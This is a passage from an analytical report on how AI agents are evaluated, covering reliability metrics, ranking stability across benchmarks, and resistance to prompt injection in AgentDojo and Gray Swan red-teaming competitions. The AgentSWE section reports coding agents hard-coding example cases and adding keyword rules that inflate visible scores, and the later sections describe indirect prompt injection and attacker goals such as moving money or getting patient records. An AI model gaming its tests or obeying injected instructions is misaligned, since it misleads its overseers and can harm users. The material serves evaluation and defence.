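Part of this contrast comes from the scales. Reliability starts at 0.69 for an agent that fails five tasks out of six, so it has less room to rise than accuracy. The best agent closes 76% of the gap between the weakest agent and a perfect score on accuracy, and 58% on reliability. Accuracy still rises more, but the difference is smaller than in the raw scores.

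Calibration and safety improved most. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions from run to run, but in a different order.

Some of the differences in consistency may come from the models' temperature settings. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, which removes most of the deliberate randomness in a model's output. Reasoning models do not offer this setting, so the researchers ran them with their defaults. Zero temperature also makes the other models look more consistent than they would be in a deployment that uses a higher temperature.

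All but two agents kept at least 92% of their accuracy when faults were injected, but this was probably a mild test. According to the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error, and the successive retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of working. An error therefore reaches the agent in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021). An agent that makes 20 calls per task would see at least one error in about a third of its tasks, compared with nearly all of them if there were no retries.

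The agents differed more clearly when requests were reworded. Prompt robustness ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 across both benchmarks and from 0.66 to 1.00 on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording is harder to handle on GAIA because a slightly different reading of a question can lead an agent to an entirely different web search. τ-bench allows only a few actions, so a misreading does less damage there.

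Not every paraphrase kept the task the same, however. In one of the paper's examples, the agent must find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version names Paris, which saves the agent two steps. Other paraphrases might have lost a detail and made the task harder. Rabanser and colleagues describe only filters that removed formatting remnants and very short texts, so some of the measured sensitivity to wording may come from faulty paraphrases.

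### The order of the agents in the tracker

On the public tracker, the most reliable agent ranks fourth in accuracy, while the most accurate agent ranks third in reliability. The most reliable agent is also by far the best calibrated on GAIA, and Rabanser and colleagues single out Claude Opus 4.5 as well calibrated there, so it is probably that model.

| Measure | Most reliable agent | Most accurate agent |
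|---|---|---|
| Task score | 74.6% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Same kinds of actions | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Same order of actions | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Consistent use of resources | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Calibration | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Brier score | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Robustness to faults | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.98 | 1.00 |
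| Prompt robustness | 0.84 | 0.90 |

The most accurate agent is at least as good as the agent ranked first for reliability at giving the same result every time and at coping with faults, new formats and reworded requests. It ranks lower because it varies more in how it reaches its results and because its confidence is a poor guide to whether it has succeeded. If the consistency score counted only outcomes, the most accurate agent would rank first by 0.877 to 0.870, though rounding could account for the difference.

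The change in ranking therefore matters only to some buyers. An auditor who has to trace how each decision was made, or a firm that uses the agent's confidence to pick out doubtful cases, has a reason to prefer the most reliable agent. A firm that cares only about correct results is better off with the most accurate one.

Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA makes it possible to compare the agents on reworded requests directly. Multiplying an agent's task score by its prompt robustness gives its approximate score on the paraphrases. These are six of the 15 agents:

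| Rank by reliability on GAIA | Task score | Reliability | Prompt robustness | Approximate score on reworded requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.5% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 53% |
| 2 | 73.3% | 0.84 | 0.96 | 70% |
| 3 | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 70% |
| 4 | 76.2% | 0.82 | 0.86 | 66% |
| 5 | 25.7% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 21% |
| 8 | 62.8% | 0.79 | 0.91 | 57% |

On reworded requests, the agent ranked first for overall reliability does worse than the one ranked eighth, and the most accurate agent loses its lead of about six points over the second most accurate. For a service that receives hastily typed questions, the two most accurate agents are roughly equal, and the agent ranked first for overall reliability would be a poor choice.

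The fifth row shows how ratios can make weak agents look reliable. An agent that answers a quarter of the questions gets the same reliability score, 0.82, as one that answers three quarters. The weakest agent on GAIA, with 12.9% accuracy, has an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as the three most reliable agents, because it fails most questions every time. Such an agent may be predictable, but few firms would have a use for it. A buyer should therefore set a minimum task score before comparing reliability.

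Small differences between scores in the tracker may also be due to chance. Each of the 26 τ-bench tasks is worth almost four points of that benchmark's score, and an agent that solves about 80% of them has a standard error of up to eight points. The tracker's overall figures give τ-bench and GAIA roughly equal weight, so one τ-bench task counts for as much as six GAIA questions.

The study used one scaffold per benchmark, which adds uncertainty because model rankings are much less stable when the scaffold changes. OpenAI's models may have been at a disadvantage because Rabanser and colleagues ran them through an older interface that does not carry a model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. Keeping that reasoning made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3. The group plans to repeat the tests with Claude Code and Codex, the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI provide for their own models.

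### Faults without an error message

About 90% of the faults in the Princeton study come with a clear error, such as a timeout or a refused connection. An agent may find it harder to notice when a tool returns only part of the data. *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests both kinds of fault on 382 work tasks, such as emergency triage and customs processing. Few of these settings have a public test system, so a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, simulates the hospital's or customs office's software.

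Nine models ran the tasks under four conditions: no faults, visible errors, silent faults such as missing fields or shortened lists, and a mixture of both. By default there were two faults per task, each affecting two calls in a row. An agent could recover from any of them by asking again. The worst-case fault score is the lowest completion rate under the three fault conditions divided by the rate without faults. Five of the nine models illustrate the results:

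| Model | No faults | Visible errors | Silent faults | Mixed faults | Worst-case fault score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6% | 75.9% | 70.4% | 67.0% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 73.3% | 63.1% | 65.2% | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 68.1% | 53.9% | 63.9% | 0.75 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1% | 50.0% | 40.6% | 40.1% | 0.63 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.9% | 52.9% | 47.1% | 46.9% | 0.87 |

Visible errors lowered the nine models' average only from 67.5% to 62.6%, but silent faults lowered it to 53.4%. The tolerance for faults that agents showed in the Princeton study may therefore not extend to incomplete data.

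MiniMax M2.7 ties for first on the worst-case fault score, and GPT-5.2 comes third. This is the same problem with ratios as on GAIA: MiniMax M2.7 has the lowest completion rate of the nine when there are no faults, so its rate has less room to fall. GPT-5.2 is still the best choice for a buyer because it completes the most tasks under every condition.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 score less than a point apart without faults and nine points apart with silent faults. A buyer who expects incomplete data therefore has a good reason to prefer Gemini 3.1 Pro.

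Kimi K2.5 leads MiniMax M2.7 by 10 points without faults but trails it by 7 with mixed faults. Kimi's fault-free lead may come from the simulation. Hu and colleagues repeated the fault-free tests with two other models simulating the software, and MiniMax M2.7 finished slightly ahead both times.

The choice of simulator can also invalidate the results. When GPT-5.2 simulated the software, its output included nonexistent hospital rooms and omitted a needed specialist from a staff list, and the agents' average completion rate fell to 29.3%. With Qwen 3.5 Plus as the simulator, 24 of 28 pairs of agents ranked in the same order as with Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2 was the best agent with all three simulators.

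### Whether better models make reliability redundant

Until agents are nearly perfect, reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy, because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. One might always fail the same tasks, while the other fails different ones each time. One objection is that reliability will improve anyway as models do, since an agent that solves every task is perfectly consistent and can truthfully report full confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They also expect researchers to keep building harder benchmarks as models improve.

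Under the formula for pass^k, an agent with 80% accuracy can have a pass^4 anywhere from 0.41, if it has the same chance of success on every task, to 0.80, if it always solves the same 80% of tasks. At 95% accuracy the range is 0.81 to 0.95, and at 99% it is 0.96 to 0.99. The objection therefore becomes stronger well before accuracy reaches 100%, at least for consistency. It is weaker for robustness, because high accuracy on the original requests does not guarantee high accuracy on reworded ones.

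The tracker also gives the objection some support. The six most reliable agents are also the six most accurate, and the rank correlation between accuracy and reliability across all 15 is 0.88. A buyer who shortlisted agents by accuracy would have ended up with much the same list as one who shortlisted them by reliability.

However, some of this agreement comes from how the reliability score is calculated. The Brier score makes up a third of overall reliability, and it equals accuracy for an agent that always reports full confidence. The Brier score's rank correlation with accuracy is 0.90, compared with 0.57 for outcome consistency and 0.50 for robustness.

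Even the most accurate agent on GAIA would have had a better Brier score if it had reported 79% confidence on every question. It would have scored 0.84 instead of 0.80, on a scale where higher is better.

Among the top six agents, the rank correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is only 0.43, though this is weak evidence with so few agents. Two agents in the middle of the table have nearly equal accuracy, at 50.3% and 49.9%, but outcome consistencies of 0.55 and 0.67. The newest models in the tracker date from spring 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, so it is unclear whether such differences persist among the strongest current models.

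## From public to hidden tasks in the AssetOpsBench competition

The Princeton study reworded requests and made tools fail but kept the underlying tasks the same. A deployed agent mostly receives tasks that no benchmark contains. This difference between test tasks and those met in use, called distribution shift, can lower every agent's success rate without changing a buyer's choice, as long as the best agent still ranks first.

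Researchers can test whether a ranking of agents holds by ranking the same agents again on tasks that played no part in their development. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues did this in a competition they organised for industrial maintenance agents at CODS 2025, a data-science conference in India. They analysed the outcome in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026).

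### Eleven public tasks and eleven hidden ones

AssetOpsBench is a benchmark of 141 maintenance tasks for equipment such as chillers, which cool water for large buildings. An agent might be asked to list the failures that a chiller's temperature sensors can detect, or to work out which repair orders a crew could combine within two weeks. Four ready-made helper agents handle sensor data, failure modes, forecasts and work orders.

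The competition had two tracks. In the planning track, teams could change only the prompts and code that divide a task among the helpers. In the execution track, they could change only the code that carries out a given plan. Every entry ran on the same model, Llama 3 70B, so the competition compared parts of scaffolds rather than models.

Of the 149 registered teams, only 11 were ranked in both tracks. Each team could make up to 50 submissions, and after each one it saw its score on 11 public tasks but never the tasks themselves. The organisers then ran each team's best public submission in each track on 11 hidden tasks. Each task was scored pass or fail, so one task was worth about 9.1 points.

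Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, later added 95% intervals for the two rank correlations between public and hidden scores:

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Mean public score | 54.0% | 54.5% |
| Mean hidden score | 42.7% | 53.1% |
| Rank correlation | 0.69 | −0.13 |
| 95% interval | 0.35 to 0.87 | −0.64 to 0.45 |

In the planning track, teams that ranked high on the public tasks tended to rank high on the hidden ones, even though the average score fell by 11.3 points, or a little more than one task. A second analysis in the retrospective gives a correlation of 0.62 with a p-value of 0.04, which is consistent with a calculation that includes only the 11 teams ranked in both tracks.

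Thirteen teams are too few to support Patel and colleagues' conclusion that public scores in the execution track carry "no signal about hidden performance". The interval for the correlation includes both a strong negative value and a moderate positive one, and *Beyond Static Leaderboards* treats the result as only suggestive. The data do make very close agreement between public and hidden results unlikely. The two tracks' correlations differ by more than two standard errors, so the teams' order was probably less stable in execution than in planning.

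The hidden tasks differed little from the public ones. The retrospective's published task lists show chillers at the same site in both phases, although it describes the hidden tasks as covering unseen classes of equipment. One public task asks for a machine's work orders from 2017, and its hidden counterpart asks for the same machine's corrective work orders from that year. The average similarity between a public task and its hidden counterpart is 0.83, where 1 means identical. The competition therefore gives no evidence on whether a ranking based on chiller tasks would hold for pumps.

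### How a ranking can break without a shift

With so few tasks, the correlation could be low even without a distribution shift. For an agent that solves about 55% of tasks, the standard error of its score on a set of 11 is 15 percentage points. Smart Maintenance Crew, the leader in execution, solved eight public tasks but only five hidden ones, while the teams BlueCube and Entropians each went from five to seven. Changes of this size could easily be due to chance.

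A simple formula gives the correlation to expect between two sets of tasks of the same kind:

expected correlation = σ²/(σ² + e²),

where σ is the spread (standard deviation) of the agents' true success rates and e is the error in a measured score. If the teams' true success rates had a spread of 10 points, which is plausible when everyone uses the same model, the expected correlation would be 100/(100 + 225), or about 0.31. This is well inside the interval for execution. To separate luck from the effect of the hidden tasks, the organisers would have needed a second set of public tasks, or many more tasks in each set.

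Ties make the ranking even less stable. The 13 execution teams had only five different public scores, and the 20 planning teams had eight. Four planning teams tied for first place at 72.7%. When several teams share a score, solving one more task moves a team past all of them at once.

The tied planning entries also differed greatly. According to the retrospective's code comparison, one was equivalent to the organisers' starter template, while another had a prompt about 12 times as long. The first solved six hidden tasks and the second solved seven. A buyer could not have known from the public scores alone whether the extra work had achieved anything.

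Repeated submissions also inflate public scores, because only the best one counts. Suppose an agent has a 55% chance of solving each of the 11 tasks. It solves six on average, but the best of ten identical submissions would solve about 8.5 on average, for a score of 77%. On the hidden tasks, its average would return to six. A team that submitted an equally good agent only once would average six on the public tasks too, and would rank lower on the public leaderboard.

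This calculation overstates the effect for most real agents, since they solve some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. Teams still have an incentive to submit repeatedly, and one team completed 31 submissions in the execution track alone. Selecting lucky runs may explain part of the 11.3-point fall in planning, but the hidden tasks may also have been harder. The average scores do not show how much each contributed. The distinction matters to a buyer because harder tasks can affect all teams equally, whereas lucky runs favour the teams that submit most often.

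How the organisers combined the scores also affected who won. Within each track, public tasks had a weight of 60%, hidden tasks 30%, and a measure of semantic similarity 10%. The similarity measure ran from 0 to 1 while the other scores ran from 0 to 100, so it contributed almost nothing. Putting it on the same scale would have swapped first and second place, which were 0.23 points apart. Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of track weights and scales for the similarity measure, and the official winner came first in 44% of them.

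That winner was Smart Maintenance Crew, which solved five hidden tasks in each track. BlueCube solved six in planning and seven in execution but finished fourth. The differences of one and two tasks are too small to show that BlueCube's agent was better, but its fourth place shows how little the hidden tasks influenced the official result.

### A proposal to test how well rankings predict

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* argues that leaderboards should use predictive validity, which it defines as the correlation between agents' ranks on the tasks used for the ranking and their ranks on other tasks. It proposes three tests, from the mildest change to the strongest:

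- Held-out tasks: split the benchmark at random, keeping the same mix of categories in both parts, and compare the rankings on the two parts.
- Another subset: rank agents on five of the benchmark's six subsets, such as chillers and compressors, and check the ranking on the sixth, such as hydraulic pumps. Repeat this for each subset.
- Altered wording: rephrase the request, rename the equipment (for example, from "Chiller 6" to "Unit-CHX-06"), describe the time period differently or add irrelevant details.

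The second test would fill the largest gap left by the competition. It is feasible because *AssetOpsBench* (2025), the paper on the benchmark, describes 162 additional tasks from four other datasets, covering equipment that includes compressors and hydraulic systems. Success rates can differ greatly between types of equipment. In PHMForge, a related benchmark that the proposal cites, agents passed 84.1% of tasks on bearings and 42.7% on motors. These figures alone do not show whether the agents ranked differently on the two types of equipment.

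The proposal states what a controlled experiment would have to find for its position to count as well supported:

1. The correlation between the original and the new ranking is below 0.85 in at least two of the three tests.
2. In at least 10% of the splits, agents from the original top three fall out of the top five.
3. Agents with higher average scores tend to vary more under the new conditions, with a correlation above 0.2.
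4. The proposed score produces a different top ten from the average score, with an overlap below 0.85.

The authors promise to publish the position as refuted if these conditions fail. Stating this in advance strengthens the proposal, but two of the conditions are easy to meet. In the fourth, overlap is the number of agents on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two top-ten lists that share nine agents have an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82, so replacing a single agent is enough to meet the condition.

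Noise alone could meet the first condition. In the 11-task example, the expected correlation was 0.31 even without any shift. A fairer criterion would be whether the correlation is lower for another subset or altered wording than for an equally large set of held-out tasks. The held-out tasks would show how much noise lowers the correlation, and the other two tests would show how much further the shift lowers it.

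Nobody has yet run the full experiment. The proposal says that its claim is untested at scale and that it has no data linking its rankings to results in real deployments, such as how often operators overrule an agent. Dhaval Patel of IBM, who led the proposal, also led the work on AssetOpsBench and the retrospective, so he has an interest in the benchmark. Much of the supporting evidence comes from fourteen unpublished project reports on industrial agents, most of which extend AssetOpsBench.

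### Whether predictive validity belongs to an agent or a ranking

A correlation between ranks needs several agents, so predictive validity as defined is a property of a whole ranking. However, the proposal also gives each agent c a score of its own:

PV(c) = α·Ȳ − β·σ − γ·IQR.

Here Ȳ is the agent's average score, σ is the standard deviation of its rank across the tests, and IQR is the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) of its results on individual tasks. The weights α, β and γ would be fitted to data so that the ranking carries over to new tasks as well as possible.

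σ is a flawed measure of stability because it penalizes changes in rank, and an agent's rank depends on its competitors. Suppose Agent A scores 70% on both the old and the new tasks, while Agent B rises from 60% to 75%. A falls from first to second place and loses points for instability, although its own score has not changed. If B left the comparison, A's penalty would disappear. An agent that always comes last receives no penalty, because its rank never changes.

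When tasks are pass/fail, the IQR term can penalize a better agent more than a worse one. An agent that solves 70% of tasks has an IQR of 1, because its 25th percentile is a failure and its 75th is a success. An agent that solves 20% has an IQR of 0 and avoids the penalty. The formula also subtracts a spread in rank positions from an average score, which could repeat the scaling mistake that made the competition's similarity measure nearly irrelevant. The weights and form of the score are not settled, so these faults could still be corrected.

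A buyer would learn more from two separate figures: the agent's score on new tasks, which shows whether it is good enough, and how often the top agent stays on top, which shows whether the ranking can help the buyer choose. The proposal's second condition comes close to this.

A ranking's predictive validity also depends on which agents and tasks are involved. Hardy and colleagues make the same point about reliability, which they say depends on the things compared, the range of conditions and the design of the evaluation, not on the benchmark alone. The planning track's 0.69 comes from 20 particular entries and two particular sets of chiller tasks. It would probably have been higher if some entries had used a much weaker model, because rankings are less likely to reverse when agents differ greatly in ability.

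### Which changes of task preserve the order

Agents' rankings are most stable on tasks from the same pool, provided there are enough tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* tested this on eight benchmarks by predicting each agent's score on the full benchmark from its results on a subset of the tasks. The test included agents whose scaffolds had not been used to choose the subset, and agents released later.

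With the best selection method for each benchmark, the rank correlation between predicted and full scores stayed between 0.90 and 0.96. Averaged over all methods, it was between 0.85 and 0.91. Predictions of the scores themselves were much less stable. Their R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and can be negative for bad ones, ranged from 0.90 down to 0.54 with the best methods.

Agents can keep the same ranks when their scores change, because a change that affects them all equally doesn't alter their order. If three agents have predicted scores of 70%, 60% and 50% but actually score 50%, 40% and 30%, the rank correlation is 1 while R² is −5. A buyer could still pick the best of the three but would badly overestimate how much work it can complete.

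These rank correlations are somewhat inflated because the selected tasks are also part of the full benchmark. Even if results on different tasks were unrelated, results on k of N tasks would correlate with results on all N at about √(k/N). The paper recommends keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, which make up between 30% and 56% of a benchmark's tasks. For selections of that size, the formula gives correlations of 0.55 to 0.75. The measured correlations are clearly higher, so results on the selected tasks do help predict results on the others.

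The same holds for agents that are much alike. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied 574 test runs of a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users, as its developers changed its models, prompts and tools. When the later runs were ranked on a random 100 of the 519 test questions, the ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking on the full test. The correlation would have been about 0.44 if the questions had been unrelated. With 300 questions, it was 0.975. The full test included the selected questions and used the same runs, so this again does not test the rankings on new tasks, but it does suggest that the small number of tasks was a large part of the problem in the AssetOpsBench competition.

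The order is much less reliable between benchmarks that require different kinds of work. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* cites rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 from Exgentic, a study of general-purpose agents on six benchmarks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's nine benchmarks show a similarly wide range.

Similar content seems to make two tests' rankings agree more than a similar format does. *AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark of visual tasks for agents, compared its model rankings with those of several other tests. Its spatial-planning section had a rank correlation of 0.895 with the physical track of SpatialWorld, an interactive benchmark, across 12 models. AgentVQA as a whole correlated at only 0.67 with general questions about images, 0.59 with difficult science questions and 0.44 with questions about charts. Each comparison covers few models, so the exact values are uncertain.

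A buyer with many kinds of work benefits from testing on several benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that drawing the same number of tasks from nine benchmarks instead of one raises the reliability of a general ranking of models from 0.44 to 0.75. If the buyer has only one kind of work, tasks of that kind make a better test.

Scores on visible tasks can rank agents in the wrong order if developers have fitted their agents to those tasks, even when the hidden tasks come from the same pool. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents. In ten of the 25 assignments, the coding agent built a complete agent from a written requirement and could test it on two example cases. The researchers then ran the finished agent on six new cases, which also tested stated requirements that the examples had left out.

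Eleven of the 50 agents built this way scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples but averaged only 9.9 on the new cases. One of them had the two example cases written directly into its code. The researchers also traced runs on new cases across all the agents built from a requirement. Of these runs, 58% failed basic checks, nearly always because the program crashed or ran out of time.

This is a very large fall, but Wang and colleagues did not calculate whether the agents' ranking changed. Eleven agents scored 90 or above on the examples, so the examples could hardly have ranked them anyway. Giving the coding agent more examples did not always raise its scores on new cases either. In a separate experiment on building slide presentations, its average score on new cases was 33.5 with two examples and 15.2 with four, though each average comes from only three attempts.

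Five other assignments provide more direct evidence on order. In these, the coding agent started from a working agent and tried to raise that agent's score on an existing benchmark. The visible and new tasks came from the same pool, but the average gain was 13.1 points on the visible tasks and 1.8 on the new ones.

On one of these benchmarks, PinchBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised the original agent's score by 59.4 points on the visible tasks and lowered it by 15.1 on the new ones. It had added rules that used keywords in a request to select instructions for the visible types of task. Anyone comparing the two versions on the visible tasks would have chosen the one that did worse on new tasks. Four of the five coding agents made the PinchBench agent worse on new tasks, although only one of these losses is statistically clear.

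A buyer who adapts an agent to past cases should therefore set some of them aside and use only those to compare the new version with the old one or with a competitor. Each time the buyer changes the agent in response to results on these cases, the cases become a little more like the visible tasks in *AgentSWE*, so a long project needs a fresh set for the final choice.

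## Resistance to attack in red-teaming competitions

A benchmark gives every agent the same tasks. The hidden tasks in the AssetOpsBench competition were new to the agents, but nobody had chosen them to make a particular agent fail. An attacker can study one agent, try many inputs to make it fail, and reuse whichever one works.

An agent that mishandles one email in 10,000 would probably get a perfect score on a benchmark of 500 ordinary emails, because there is about a 95% chance that none of them would trigger the mistake. An attacker who discovers what triggers it can send such an email every day.

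The best-known attack on agents is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, with no formal way to tell them apart. Anyone who can write to an inbox, edit a web page or post a product review can therefore try to give orders to an agent that reads what they wrote. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from direct injection, in which the attacker is the person talking to the agent.

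### Three measurements in AgentDojo

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, gave agents 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: office work, a messaging service, travel booking and online banking. They also wrote 27 goals for an attacker, such as moving money to the attacker's account. Pairing each goal with every task in the same setting gives 629 cases. After each run, a program checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent did the user's task and whether it did the attacker's. This yields three measurements:

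- task success without attack: the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes when nobody interferes;
- task success under attack: the share of the 629 cases in which the agent completes the user's task and the attack has no side effects;
- attack success rate: the share of the 629 cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

An agent can fail at both tasks, so the last two figures need not add up to 100%. These are six of the ten models, all from 2024 or earlier:

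| Model | Task success without attack | Task success under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.4% | 54.1% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.1% | 34.2% | 12.2% |
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |

Ranking the ten models by task success gives nearly the reverse of ranking them by resistance to attack (rank correlation −0.79). The rankings by task success with and without an attack are much more similar (0.71). The published margins of error, up to four points, are probably too small because the 629 cases reuse the same 97 tasks and 27 goals. But the 36-point gap between the attack success rates of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus is far too large to be noise.

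Whether a buyer should have passed over the top scorer depends on how many of the agent's tasks contain an attack. Suppose a successful attack costs ten times as much as a failed task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completes 11.6 points more of the undisturbed tasks than Claude 3 Opus, but attacks succeed against it 22.6 points more often. If q is the share of tasks with an attack, and the small difference in task success under attack is ignored, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is better as long as

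(1 − q) × 11.6 > q × 22.6 × 10,

which holds for q below about 5%. An assistant that reads only a firm's internal documents may well stay under this limit. One that opens email from strangers might not.

### Agents that look secure because they do little

Command R+ has by far the lowest attack success rate in the table, with six successful attacks in 629 cases, but it also completes only a quarter of its ordinary tasks. An agent that did nothing would have an attack success rate of 0%, and Debenedetti and colleagues point out that weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection has worked.

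AgentDojo can give an agent the attacker's goals as ordinary requests as well as through attacks, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes. Comparing the results helps distinguish resistance to an attack from inability to carry out its goals. Suppose one agent completes 5% of these goals when asked openly and 1% under attack, while another completes 90% and 11%. The first has the lower attack success rate, but attacks succeed on one in five of the goals it can complete, compared with about one in eight for the second.

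A low attack success rate can also be misleading when an agent has a safeguard, because it doesn't show how many tasks the agent can still complete. Debenedetti and colleagues tested two safeguards separately on GPT-4o. A detector that stops the agent whenever it flags suspicious text reduced the attack success rate to about 8%. A tool filter, which makes the model choose the tools it needs before reading any outside material, reduced it to 7.5%. Under attack, the agent completed 56% of its tasks with the filter but only 21% with the detector, which raised many false alarms.

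*PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing such safeguards, reports a more extreme case. On a set of questions about documents, a detector called AttentionTracker had an attack success rate of 0% against every attack, but the system's score for useful answers was also zero, even without an attack. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) notes that a detector that blocks everything will always have a 0% attack success rate. The rate is therefore informative only alongside a measure of useful work.

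### The 2025 competition and its benchmark

AgentDojo's main comparison uses one fixed attack. To find out what determined people could do, the security company Gray Swan AI held a public competition in March and April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers as sponsors. Zou, Lin and colleagues report the results in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Almost 2,000 participants attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 scenarios, for prizes worth $171,800. In one scenario, the agent acted as a medical clerk and participants tried to obtain another patient's records.

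The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. They made every model violate its rules in every kind of behaviour tested. Zou and colleagues report a higher attack success rate, 12.7%, because they divide by user sessions rather than attempts. By that measure, indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%, so an agent that reads outside material faces a different risk from one that only talks to customers.

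The researchers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks to form the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark and ran them on 19 models. The models violated their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios after one attack per scenario, and most were close to 100% after ten. A buyer could have ranked the models by their results after one attack, but after ten the results differed little between most models.

Zou and colleagues found only a limited relation between robustness and capability, which they measured with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. More capable models were generally somewhat less vulnerable, but with many exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were similarly capable but differed greatly in robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but was not correspondingly harder to attack. Extra computation while answering did not reliably improve robustness either.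 Reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all.

In AgentDojo, by contrast, the more capable models were easier to attack. One likely reason for the difference is that by 2025 even the weaker models could carry out most of the actions attackers wanted, so incompetence no longer protected them. The studies also measured capability differently. AgentDojo used task scores, while the competition used GPQA scores and did not record how well each agent did its ordinary work. The competition therefore shows that general ability does not predict security well, but not whether the best agent for these 44 jobs would also have been the safest.

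### Newer models in the 2026 results

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a later Gray Swan competition with 13 newer models and only indirect attacks. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its reply to the user. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

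Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5% of attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 8.5%. The correlation between attack success rates and GPQA scores was again weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only 4.8% of the time. Larger Claude models were more robust, with rates of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training affect its robustness more than its capability does.

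Anthropic proposed this competition, and the paper's authors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. But the participants saw only anonymised model names, so they could not have favoured a particular company.

A third study, *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), used prepared attacks instead of human opponents. It tested 19 models on 40 long command-line tasks with 56 kinds of attack. Attacks succeeded in between 3.2% and 41.9% of runs, depending on the model. The correlation between a model's attack success rate and its score on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, was −0.28. The length of a model's runs when there was no attack was a better predictor, with a correlation of about 0.50. This may be because an agent that takes more steps reads more material that could contain an attack. Within each model, though, longer runs were no more vulnerable, so the difference between models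 may have some other cause.

### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

An attack success rate of 1% sounds safe, but attackers rarely stop after one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For p = 1% and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Three rates from the 2026 competition give the following chances:

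| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The difference between the models matters more for some harms than for others. If each successful attack leads a firm to issue one wrong refund, the expected loss is 17 times higher with Gemini 2.5 Pro than with Claude Opus 4.5, however many attempts there are. If a single success exposes the whole customer database, an attacker with 1,000 attempts will almost certainly get it with either model. In that case, choosing the more robust model is not enough, and the firm should not give the agent access to the database.

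Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate the chance of a successful attack. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts in 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, about seven scenarios would have had no successful attacks, but 24 had none. Uneven numbers of attempts may explain part of this difference, but the model's weaknesses were probably concentrated in certain scenarios. If half of all scenarios had a 2% success rate and the other half 0%, the average would still be 1%, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario would succeed at least once only 43% of the time.

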